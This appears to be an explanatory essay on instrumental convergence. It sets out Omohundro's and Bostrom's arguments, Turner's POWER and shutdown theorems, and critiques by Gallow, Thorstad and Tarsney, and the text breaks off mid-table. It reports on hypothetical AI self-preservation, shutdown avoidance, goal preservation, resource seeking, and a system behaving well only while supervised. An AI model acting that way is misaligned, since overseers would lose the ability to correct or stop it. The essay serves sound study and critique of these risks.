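# Why goal-directed agents seek options and resources, and how this compares with competitive accumulation in economies and states

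## The claim, its terms and its origin

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with widely different goals have reason to want many of the same things as means to those goals. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem, a laboratory trying to cure a disease and a politician trying to win an election would all have reason to accept more money, time or computing power if it were free. The mathematician could run longer searches, the laboratory could test more compounds, and the politician could pay for polling.

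The idea is best known from AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. In that field, it supports the worry that a machine with a harmless-looking goal might still compete with people for resources. Little of the reasoning is specific to machines, so if it is sound, it should also apply to people, firms and states. All of these accumulate money, land, arms or influence well beyond their immediate needs, though it is harder to tell whether they do so for the same reason.

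### The terms

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. The same object can be either. For example, most people want money for what it buys, but a few seem to want it for its own sake.

A goal-directed agent, in the sense used here, is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by supposing that it picks actions for the results it expects from them. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. In their example a mouse has cheese to its left or its right, with equal chance, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. One way to predict the mouse is to give each direction a probability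 of one half. Another is to suppose that the mouse is after the cheese but not perfectly good at getting it, and the best-fitting version of that hypothesis gives the cheese side 80%. Score each prediction by the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

- guessing at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- supposing a goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's degree of goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this odd result because they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental.

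Such a number may not measure a property of the mouse. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that it measures only how well a chosen model fits a system, so goal-directedness has no objective measure. If that is right, it weakens the convergence claim less than one might expect, because that claim is itself about prediction, but it does mean that a good fit in one setting does not guarantee a good fit in another.

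The definition also leaves open how an agent works internally. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) warns against reading too much planning into behaviour such as a squirrel burying nuts for the winter. It also describes a company that replaces its chief executive's planning with separate programs: one generates plans, another forecasts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another splits the chosen plan into tasks. Together the programs aim at lawful long-term earnings, though no single program has to. Firms and states may likewise be goal-directed even when none of their members holds the overall goal.

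A *resource* is a stock, such as money, energy or computing power, that an agent can turn into many different results. *Optionality* is the range of outcomes an agent can still choose among later. The two often go together, but not always. A traveller who puts off buying a ticket can still choose any destination, yet has no more money than before, while a castaway with a chest of gold has plenty of resources but few options. *Power* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. It depends on resources and options, as well as skill, knowledge and position.

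### Omohundro's drives

The modern form of the claim comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An early version, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), listed four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The better-known version, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), appeared in a conference volume in 2008. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that a system will have "unless explicitly counteracted".

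The argument starts from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles without ever ending up better off by its own preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, Omohundro used this example to argue that a system able to rewrite itself will remove such inconsistencies, because they waste resources and let others exploit it. In the limit, the system becomes an agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent scores every possible outcome, weights each score by its probability, and picks the action with the highest average. Omohundro then derived the drives by asking what would raise that average.

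Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. It would win no more games if someone unplugged it, and would play less chess if someone rewrote its goal to include checkers, so it has a reason to prevent both. As Omohundro explained in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), it also needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. It has a reason to acquire resources quickly, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. Its goal gives no negative weight to theft or murder, so it doesn't rule out either.

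The first step of this argument is weaker than the later ones. An agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that optimisation must produce expected-utility maximisers. But the case for gathering resources requires much less than perfect consistency, since the robot only has to work out that money pays for tutors and that tutors improve its chess.

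### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its name and its usual definition in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for many different final goals and in many different circumstances. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such values. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, even though they don't feel an urge to do it.

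A related claim, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and does not include wisdom or decency. The thesis has small exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which combinations are possible, not which are likely or easy to build.

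If the orthogonality thesis is right, we can't predict what an intelligent agent will do by assuming that its intelligence makes it care about what we care about. The convergence thesis partly makes up for this, because it lets us guess at some of the agent's means even if we know nothing about its final goal.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that orthogonality fails for language models, which learn from large amounts of human writing. According to the paper, these models absorb human values along with human knowledge by imitating human argument, so they will not adopt a subgoal merely because it could in principle lead to the final goal. This does not refute Bostrom, because a fact about one way of building minds does not limit which minds are possible. It is a stronger objection to treating a real system's goals as a random draw from all possible goals. If training on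 human text reliably produces something close to human values, we already know a good deal about what goals a system trained that way will have.

Bostrom lists five convergent goals, and for each of them gives conditions under which the reason weakens.

| Goal | Why it helps | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can still act for its goal | The goal does not reach into the future, or exact copies can carry on the work |
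| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals) | A future self with the same goals will go on serving them | A change of goals would win others' trust, satisfy a goal about one's own goals, or save storage |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning gives better decisions | Reliable advice is at hand, or learning costs more than it returns |
| Technological perfection | The same inputs yield more | Developing or adopting the technology costs too much, or the agent has no use for it |
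| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project | The agent lacks cheap means of gathering or using them, or rivals already hold them |

Goal preservation is a contested part of the claim. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

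Resource acquisition is the entry that matters most here, and Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can lead to an unlimited amount of it. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent will continue as long as it gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for its effort. The example depends entirely on the agent giving up nothing. If each check required a fixed sacrifice, another one would eventually not be worth it. Bostrom's answer is that mature technology would reduce the sacrifice to almost nothing, since a single self-copying space probe could go on to harvest a large part of the universe. This argument applies to a very advanced agent without rivals. Bostrom says that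 agents with poorer technology, or with competitors of similar strength, may not find expansion worthwhile.

The list of five does not include optionality or power, which later writers added. Tarsney notes that power has little explicit role in Omohundro's or Bostrom's early papers. Most of the list fits naturally under power, since survival, information and resources all increase what an agent can do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and gives it a mathematical form, which allows proofs about when agents will seek it.

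Using the word "power" risks making the claim true by definition. If "power" means being able to get what one wants without giving anything up, every agent has a use for it, but Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that the same is true of free birthday candles. If power means having more options, the claim can be false, because extra options can have drawbacks. A longer menu takes longer to read, and having more choices than one's neighbours can cause resentment.

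### Useful, worth pursuing, pursued at any cost

Doubts about how much Omohundro had shown came early. *AI prediction case study 5* separated a weaker claim, that an AI of generic design could end up with the drives, from a stronger one, that it very likely would, and found strong evidence in Omohundro's paper for the weaker claim. More recent critics have identified the gap more precisely. Gallow argues that Bostrom's definition relies on a bad inference, from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably pursue. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow's own projects, but Gallow is not trying to become one because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth and would probably fail.

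Some invented numbers show the size of the gap. Suppose you have a 20% chance of achieving your life's goal as things stand, and a billion dollars would raise it to 60%. Suppose also that chasing the billion eats the years you would have spent on the goal, so that if you fail to get rich your chance drops to 10%. With a probability *p* of getting rich, the chase gives you

0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

and this beats 20% only if *p* is above one in five. For nearly everyone it is far below that. The money would triple your chances, and pursuing it would still be a mistake. A gift has no such price, which is why the mathematician, the laboratory and the politician would all take one.

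In Gallow's second example, which doesn't involve money, an agent wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring better technology or more resources would only delay the delivery.

One common reply is that any action would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes minor drawbacks is assuming something about the agent's desires, which orthogonality was supposed to rule out. This seems half right. Better technology reduces the energy and materials an action requires, whatever the agent wants, as with Bostrom's probe. But delay, risk and side effects are drawbacks only to an agent that minds them, and intelligence alone does not determine whether it does.

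Something can be worth pursuing without outweighing every other consideration. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with another example about money. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, and Thorstad works for a salary, but would not rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law count too. Very few people rob banks, and fewer still seek control of the whole world, which most would not even enjoy. Thorstad argues that arguments for catastrophe from AI must show that agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and that showing power to be useful, or even worth some effort, does not show this.

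Omohundro's chess robot values its tutors as a means to an end, just as Thorstad values his salary. But the robot would rob the bank because, unlike Thorstad, it has no final goal that theft would damage. The strongest version of the claim therefore also assumes that nothing else the agent values outweighs the gain. Thorstad doubts this assumption for AI systems trained on human writing. He reports asking the language model GPT-4o, in the role of a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a model can recognise competing values when asked about them, but thin evidence about how an agent acts over a long task when nobody has raised the question.

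Several mechanisms could make it worthwhile for many different agents to acquire options and resources. Keeping options open lets an agent pursue more possible goals, and protects it when it does not yet know what it will want or face. Resources put to work early can produce more resources, and agents that stop gathering them can lose out to competitors. An agent that pursues a means for long enough can also come to value it as an end in itself.

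## Proofs that most reward functions favour keeping options open

The first of these mechanisms rests on counting. If one road leads to a single town and another leads to ten, we can tell that the second suits more travellers without knowing where any of them is going. Turner and colleagues proved theorems based on this idea for agents that always choose optimally. Most later proofs about power-seeking build on their model.

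### A world with the rewards left blank

The model is a Markov decision process, a simplified world in which the agent sees its current state at each step and picks an action that takes it to the next state. Chance may affect which state comes next, but the odds depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. In noughts and crosses against an opponent with fixed habits, for example, the state is the board, and the order of the earlier moves is irrelevant.

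A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives for every step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. A policy assigns an action to each state, and an optimal policy gives the agent the largest possible discounted total.

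Researchers usually fix a reward function and then look for the optimal policy. Turner and colleagues fixed only the states and actions, and asked which actions are optimal under many different reward functions. Their main example has eight states. From the start, the agent has three moves, and it can never return:

- It can enter a dead end, a state that it can never leave, such as being shut down.
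- It can go left, into a hall that leads to a lower and an upper room. It can stay in the lower room for ever, but each visit to the upper room lasts only one step.
- It can go right, into a hall that also leads to a lower and an upper room. Here it can stay in either room for ever, or move between them.

The agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, but in different rooms. On the right, it can also settle in the upper room.

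### The POWER score

To compare how well placed an agent is in different states, Turner and colleagues defined a score:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects when it starts in state s with reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent did not choose that state. E is the average over reward functions. The factor in front keeps the score from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

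Suppose that every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. At the dead end, the agent collects the same reward r for ever:

r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ)

Subtracting the first r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r. The average of r is 1/2, so the dead end scores 1/2. In either right-hand room, the agent can spend every later step in whichever of the two rooms gives more reward. By the same arithmetic, each of these rooms scores the average of the larger of two random rewards, which is 2/3.

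The lower left room's score falls in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). If the upper room is the better one, the agent can collect its reward only every other step. This lowers the score more for a patient agent than for an impatient one. The score is 0.61 when γ is 0.5 and drops towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

These scores depend on which reward functions are averaged. If the only one included gives reward only in the dead end, the dead end gets the highest possible score. A general claim about options therefore needs stronger support than an average over one convenient set of reward functions, and the swapping argument described below provides it.

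### How much another option adds

The scores of 1/2 for one option and 2/3 for two follow a general formula. If n options have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that all of them fall below x is xⁿ, so the chance that the best one exceeds x is 1 − xⁿ. Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the average value of the best option, n/(n + 1).

| Number of options | Average value of the best | Added by the last option |
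|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| 11 | 0.917 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 |

The gain from each extra option shrinks fast, so on these grounds an agent has a strong reason to want a second option but almost no reason to want an eleventh. If acquiring each extra option reduced its reward by 0.02, the agent would stop at six.

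How fast the gain shrinks depends on the distribution. Here no option can be worth more than 1, and an agent with ten options already expects the best of them to be worth close to that. If values have no ceiling, a late option can still be far better than the rest. With an exponential distribution, in which large values are rare but always possible, the eleventh option adds about 9% of the average value of a single option, compared with 1.5% in the table. The options also have to differ, because ten copies of one outcome are worth no more than one copy.

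The theorems count how many reward functions favour the wider choice, not how much more reward it offers, so a large majority can favour an option that is only slightly better under each. Suppose one branch leads to ten outcomes and another to eleven, with each outcome's value drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The wider branch contains the best outcome for 11 of every 21 reward functions, or 52%, so "most" favour it, but its best outcome is worth only 0.008 more on average than the narrower branch's.

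### The swapping argument

If a very patient agent in the eight-state example gets 5 per step in the lower left room, 2 in the upper left, 1 in the lower right, 3 in the upper right and nothing elsewhere, it goes left and stays in the lower room. If every left-hand state then swaps rewards with its counterpart on the right, the 5 moves to the lower right room and the agent goes right.

The same exchange works for every reward function that makes left better than right, at any discount rate:

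1. After the exchange, the right branch offers everything that the left branch offered before, so it is worth at least as much as left was.
2. Before the exchange, left was worth more than right.
3. Before the exchange, right was worth at least as much as left is now, because the left branch copies only part of what the right branch allows.

Right is therefore worth more than left after the exchange. Making the same exchange again restores the original rewards, so no two reward functions can turn into the same one. Each reward function that favours left is thus paired with a different one that favours right, so at least as many favour right as favour left.

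More reward functions can favour going right, though, because some favour that wider branch both before and after the exchange. For example, if the reward is 5 in the upper right room, 3 in the lower left and 0 elsewhere, the agent goes right for the 5. After the exchange, the 3 is on the right and the 5 is in the upper left room, where the agent can't stay. Going back and forth on the left would average 2.5 per step, so the agent does better to go right again and get 3 per step.

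### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues define the *orbit* of a reward function as the set of all functions made by rearranging its values among the states. If there are eight states, each with a different value, the orbit has 40,320 members. When they write that most reward functions favour right over left, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many members favour right as favour left.

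A tie satisfies this definition, and one occurs among the reward functions that give a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. These eight functions form one orbit. Three put the reward on the left, three put it on the right, and two put it at the start or in the dead end and so favour neither side. Turner and colleagues also prove that the reverse claim, with left and right exchanged, is false, so in at least some orbits more reward functions favour right than left.

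The definition counts every rearrangement equally, but it does not assume that an engineer is equally likely to produce each of them. According to a footnote in the 2021 paper, some may be more likely than others in practice. "Most" therefore refers to a count of possible reward functions, and inferring the probability that a real agent will do something requires a further premise.

The move to the state with the higher POWER score is also not always optimal for more reward functions. In one of the paper's counterexamples, an agent can move to a state that scores 3/4 or one that scores 2/3, and moving to the lower-scoring state is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. For most reward functions the higher-scoring state is a detour, as a busy rail junction would be for a traveller who could take a direct train.

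### What the shutdown result covers

The result most directly relevant to AI safety applies to agents that care only about their average reward per step in the very long run (γ = 1). Suppose such an agent can reach a shutdown state and at least one other state where it could stay for ever. In every orbit, ending up somewhere other than shutdown is best for at least as many reward functions as ending up shut down. If there is a third state where the agent could stay, then in some orbits avoiding shutdown is best for strictly more reward functions. In the eight-state example with independent uniform rewards, the dead end is the best place to end up for a little under a quarter of reward functions.

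The same theorem covers every state in which an agent could stay for ever, including shutdown. It implies, for example, that a robot that can idle anywhere in a room will tend not to end up idling at its exact centre. The robot can still pass through the centre on its way elsewhere, but no agent can pass through shutdown, so an agent has to avoid shutdown altogether to end up anywhere else. In the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour dodging a nearby ghost, because doing so keeps thousands of possible endings open.

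The restriction to very patient agents matters because an agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, left and right are equally likely to be its best move, whatever lies beyond the halls. For values of γ in between, the swapping argument needs one branch to contain an exact copy of the other. The branches don't match, because the agent receives the permanent reward at once in the dead end but has to cross a hall first on the left. That delay doesn't affect a long-run average. Thorstad, in a simplified retelling, extends the shutdown result to every discount rate, which Turner and colleagues did not prove. They showed that POWER scores change continuously as γ approaches 1, but left the corresponding link for optimal actions to future work.

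The theorem also does not specify how an agent would avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". The proof shows only that most reward functions rank some other ending above shutdown. Whether the agent can reach that ending by hiding, bargaining or doing its job well depends on its environment.

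### Agents that choose imperfectly

Assuming that an agent always chooses the best action is an odd way to measure its power. Some series of actions would lead you to buy the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery, because you can't tell which ticket to buy. In a similar example from an appendix to the 2021 paper, an agent chooses between a branch with two easily found outcomes and a branch with three outcomes, two of which each require finding a single action among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. The three-outcome branch has the higher POWER score, but an agent that learns by trial and error would have more real choice in the two-outcome branch.

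*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) keeps the swapping argument but drops the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns a decision. The procedure is *retargetable* towards a set of outcomes if rearranging the setting can redirect its decision to an outcome in that set.

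Their example is Pac-Man with three possible endings, which are death by ghost, an apple or a cherry. Suppose the agent values them at 10, 5 and 0, so it heads for the ghost. If the ghost and the apple swap values, it goes for the apple, and if the ghost and the cherry swap instead, it goes for the cherry. Of the six ways to assign the three values, two favour death and four favour fruit. More generally, if each setting that leads to the narrow set of outcomes has n permissible rearrangements that lead to the wide set, and no two of these rearrangements coincide, then at least n times as many settings lead to the wide set as to the narrow one.

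The theorem covers many agents that are far from optimal. One of Turner and Tadepalli's procedures takes a setting from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost if the setting is 1 and to the fruit otherwise. It has no goals, but it still avoids the ghost on five of the six settings. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always sends Pac-Man to the ghost, because changing the setting cannot change where he goes.

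Turner and Tadepalli also study Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a temple full of traps and treasure. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it. If an agent can ensure that after 1,000 steps it sees whichever screen has the highest reward, most reward functions will send it out of the room. An older learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards can't send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores better and stays in the room for a key will leave for a sword if someone swaps the rewards for the two items. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. That seems plausible, since much of a system's usefulness comes from being able to direct it to many different ends.

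Suppose that in the same game the player will die unless it climbs down the ladder, which is one of five possible first moves. If we rearrange rewards among the five moves, most arrangements make the player die, because the other four moves are fatal. If we rearrange rewards among the situations that the player could later reach, most arrangements keep it alive. The mathematics is equally valid in both cases, so the conclusion that agents tend to stay alive relies on the assumption that their settings apply to outcomes rather than to moves.

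### Agents shaped by training

The goal that a trained system learns may differ from the reward function its designers wrote. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to extend the result to learned goals. They start with the set of all goals for which everything the trained agent does in familiar situations is optimal. The training rewards cannot distinguish between these goals.

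CoinRun, a game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin, illustrates this. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the rewards were consistent with two goals, "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put an agent in a new situation, from which it can reach no state that it saw in training. It can shut down or carry on. Exchanging the rewards of these unfamiliar states makes no difference to how well a goal fits the training, so the swapping argument can start again:

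1. Suppose the agent's goal makes shutdown its best choice.
2. Shutdown pays its reward once, while a state that the agent can keep returning to pays repeatedly. For shutdown to win, its single reward must be larger than the reward for that other state.
3. Exchange the two rewards. The larger reward now comes repeatedly and the smaller one only once, so the agent carries on.

With n such states to return to, each goal that favours shutdown is matched by n others that favour carrying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% when n is nine. A state qualifies only if the agent is patient enough that repeated visits to it are worth more than one immediate visit. If the agent reaches the state on its third move and can then stay, the visits are worth γ²/(1 − γ) in total, which exceeds 1 once γ is above about 0.62.

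Krakovna and Kramar list many simplifying assumptions. The agent must learn a goal, and training must select that goal at random, with equal probability, from all the goals compatible with its training. There must be finitely many states and actions, rewards can't be negative, the agent must be patient, and the new situation must be cut off from everything the agent saw in training.

Some of the model's assumptions bias the comparison towards survival. Rewards can't be negative, so no agent is ever penalised for staying on. Shutdown also gives its reward only once, so an agent rewarded for being off gets much less in total than it would from a state with the same reward where it could stay. In the 2021 model, an agent that reached the dead end kept receiving its reward for ever.

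The assumption that goals are drawn at random is a bigger problem. If training had picked the CoinRun agent's goal at random from every way of rewarding unfamiliar states, the agent should have done something arbitrary when the coin moved, but it went to the end of the level as it always had. This is good evidence that training can produce a goal nobody intended, and it suggests that such a goal will resemble what worked before, unlike one drawn uniformly at random.

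### Does the count predict anything?

Thorstad makes a similar objection to all of these theorems. Suppose you value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the values were swapped, you would rob her, but it doesn't follow that you are lucky not to be a robber. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. Adding more possible crimes would raise that proportion without making you any more likely to commit one. Thorstad concludes that we can learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its values, especially if the agent has some capacity to learn values from reasonably good training.

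One reply is that training determines an agent's values only in the situations it covers. People have long experience of old ladies and streets, but a powerful system may face choices unlike anything in its training. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem addresses this case. It weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because learned values extend to new cases in patterns, and the number of unfamiliar states doesn't obviously affect those patterns.

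A better reply describes how training could favour dangerous goals, rather than counting how many goals are dangerous. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with a far-reaching goal of its own would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would then reinforce the goal that led it to behave well. On this account, power-seeking goals don't need to be numerous, because training strengthens them once they appear. The argument assumes that such a goal has already formed and that the system understands its situation well enough to act on it.

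Thorstad's second objection is to the counting itself. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can wander about counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Anyone who trusts the count should then conclude that designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, but that would mean conceding that the number of states isn't what matters.

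Defenders can accept the second of these and count only outcomes that the agent's goals treat as different. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which ten copies of one outcome were worth no more than a single copy. Staying active in the real world also seems to matter for more goals than counting sheep does. But this way of counting assumes something about what agents care about, and the theorems were appealing because they didn't specify the reward function.

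In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In a footnote to their paper from the same year, Turner and Tadepalli already cautioned that reward changes a network during training and need not become what the network aims at. Turner later conceded that reasoning about optimal policies at all had been a mistake, and regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on such theorems. He still thinks the theorems reveal something about the goals an agent represents internally and plans with.

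That remaining use is reasonable. An agent doesn't need the best possible plan to notice that most plans fail if someone switches it off. If its goal reaches into the future and it can plan moderately well, it still has the basic reason to stay active. But the proofs are about possible goals, and they can't show which goals are likely.

The proofs also do not show that agents will accumulate resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek a high POWER score would disempower anyone else. Thorstad points out that a high score is just as useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. Gallow doubts that disempowering people would keep options open, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney expects such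 results to predict more when an agent has a chance at near-absolute power. In the expected-maximum table, an agent with ten good options gains very little from an eleventh, so a reason to accumulate without limit would have to come from something other than the number of options.

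## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown

The proofs about reward functions describe an agent that receives a number at every step and adds the numbers up. Many goals, such as keeping a promise, depend on a whole sequence of events rather than a running total. Gallow and Tarsney drop the assumption that an agent's goal is such a total. Each assumes almost nothing about what an agent wants and asks what it will probably do if it is rational. Gallow finds no general tendency to gather resources or stay alive, while Tarsney finds a real but limited tendency to choose power. Both use standard expected-utility theory, so the difference must come from how they describe the agent's choices.

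### Drawing desires at random

Gallow represents an agent's desires by assigning a number to each possible world, meaning each way the whole of history might go. The better a world satisfies the desires, the higher its number. Gallow draws these numbers at random, on three conditions: every world has the same expected value, a value some distance above that average is as likely as one the same distance below it, and each world's value is independent of the others.

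The agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as hiring a lawyer and robbing a bank, whatever the acts achieve and even if one of them brings great wealth. For any desires that favour the robbery, reflecting every value about the average, so that a world 3 points above it moves to 3 points below, produces desires that favour hiring the lawyer. The reflected desires are exactly as likely as the originals.

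With three or more acts, even odds between each pair don't guarantee even odds overall. Suppose one act has a single certain result, another has two equally likely results and another has four, and no two acts can lead to the same world. An act with many possible results averages many independent random values, so its expected utility tends to stay close to the middle. It is rarely the best act and rarely the worst. If the values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, an act's expected utility has standard deviation

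σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of its possible results. This gives σ for the certain act, 0.71σ for the one with two results and 0.5σ for the one with four. Their chances of being the agent's best choice are 38%, 33% and 29%, the same figures that Gallow gives in an illustration. In Gallow's terms, random desires favour acts that leave less to chance.

The effect is small, and no act becomes very unlikely when there are only a few to choose from. Gallow proves that each of *n* acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, or 25% when there are three. An act can also be more likely than any alternative and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

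Gallow doubts that this bias favours the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own mind can't foresee what the improved mind will decide, so the improvement may leave more to chance. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may also make the future less predictable than destroying the agent would.

### Choosing now in order to choose later

The results change when one choice leads to others. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose one of four other prizes tomorrow. A *resolute* agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. Four of the five plans begin with waiting, so it waits with probability 4/5. A *sophisticated* agent chooses its next move by predicting what it will choose later. It compares today's prize with the best of the other four, and also waits with probability 4/5. The two can behave differently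 in harder problems, but Gallow finds that both lean towards moves that allow more choices later.

A similar calculation favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can keep them and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. This gives three possible histories, two of which involve keeping its desires. If the agent's values for these histories are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best history is one of those two with probability two thirds. The agent therefore probably keeps its desires, even though it may care directly about whether they change. This probability doesn't show that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, a claim that *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies.

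An action that gives an agent more choices later may also put its survival at risk. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with stopping. If the game allows at most two rounds and the agent's desires are drawn from a normal distribution, a resolute agent, meaning one that sticks to its plan, plays at least once about 64% of the time. Longer games make playing even more likely. The model treats death like any other outcome, so random desires are as likely to rate it above average as below.

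A reader of Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that it left out the most important kind of action, the kind that puts an agent in a better position for later, such as improving technology. Gallow replied that such actions are subject to two opposing biases. More plans begin with moves that open up later choices, which favors these actions, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow did not know which bias was stronger. The reader answered that comparing first moves differs from comparing whole plans. Almost all of the best plans might start by improving technology, even if a plan that starts that way is no likelier to beat any particular rival plan.

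The reader also described a case in which neither bias applies, because everything is predictable and the number of available moves never changes. Technology only makes each move larger. An agent can turn a dial ten times by 0.01 each, for a total of 0.1, or use its first move to get a better gearbox and then turn the dial nine times by 0.1 each, for a total of 0.9. It will get the gearbox whether it wants the dial as high or as low as possible.

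Gallow's model leaves out this advantage because it gives every history an independent value. A distant dial setting is then no more likely to be very good than a nearby one, and buying the gearbox leads to no more histories than any other first move. Several readers objected that similar worlds usually have similar values. This is true of nearly every goal anyone has described. For example, someone who would welcome £1,000 would also welcome £1,001. Gallow chose the independence assumption as the most natural way to represent complete ignorance, and it does that well enough, but it excludes the most familiar reason for wanting better tools, which is that they help us get more of whatever we want.

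### Comparing menus

Tarsney compares the positions that an agent's actions lead to. Each position has a menu, which is the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that the agent could bring about by following some strategy from there. If the agent can bring about either of two lotteries, it can also toss a coin to choose between them. In this setting, having more power means having a wider menu.

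Tarsney places weaker conditions on a random agent's utilities than Gallow does. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes does not change how likely they are, that no range of utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He does not assume that utilities are independent, or that high values are as common as low ones. He then defines four ways in which position A can give more power than position B.

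| Sense of power | When A gives more power than B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A's menu contains all of B's and something more | Is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | B's menu lies inside A's, with room to spare in every direction | Chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after some relabelling of the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose A as B |
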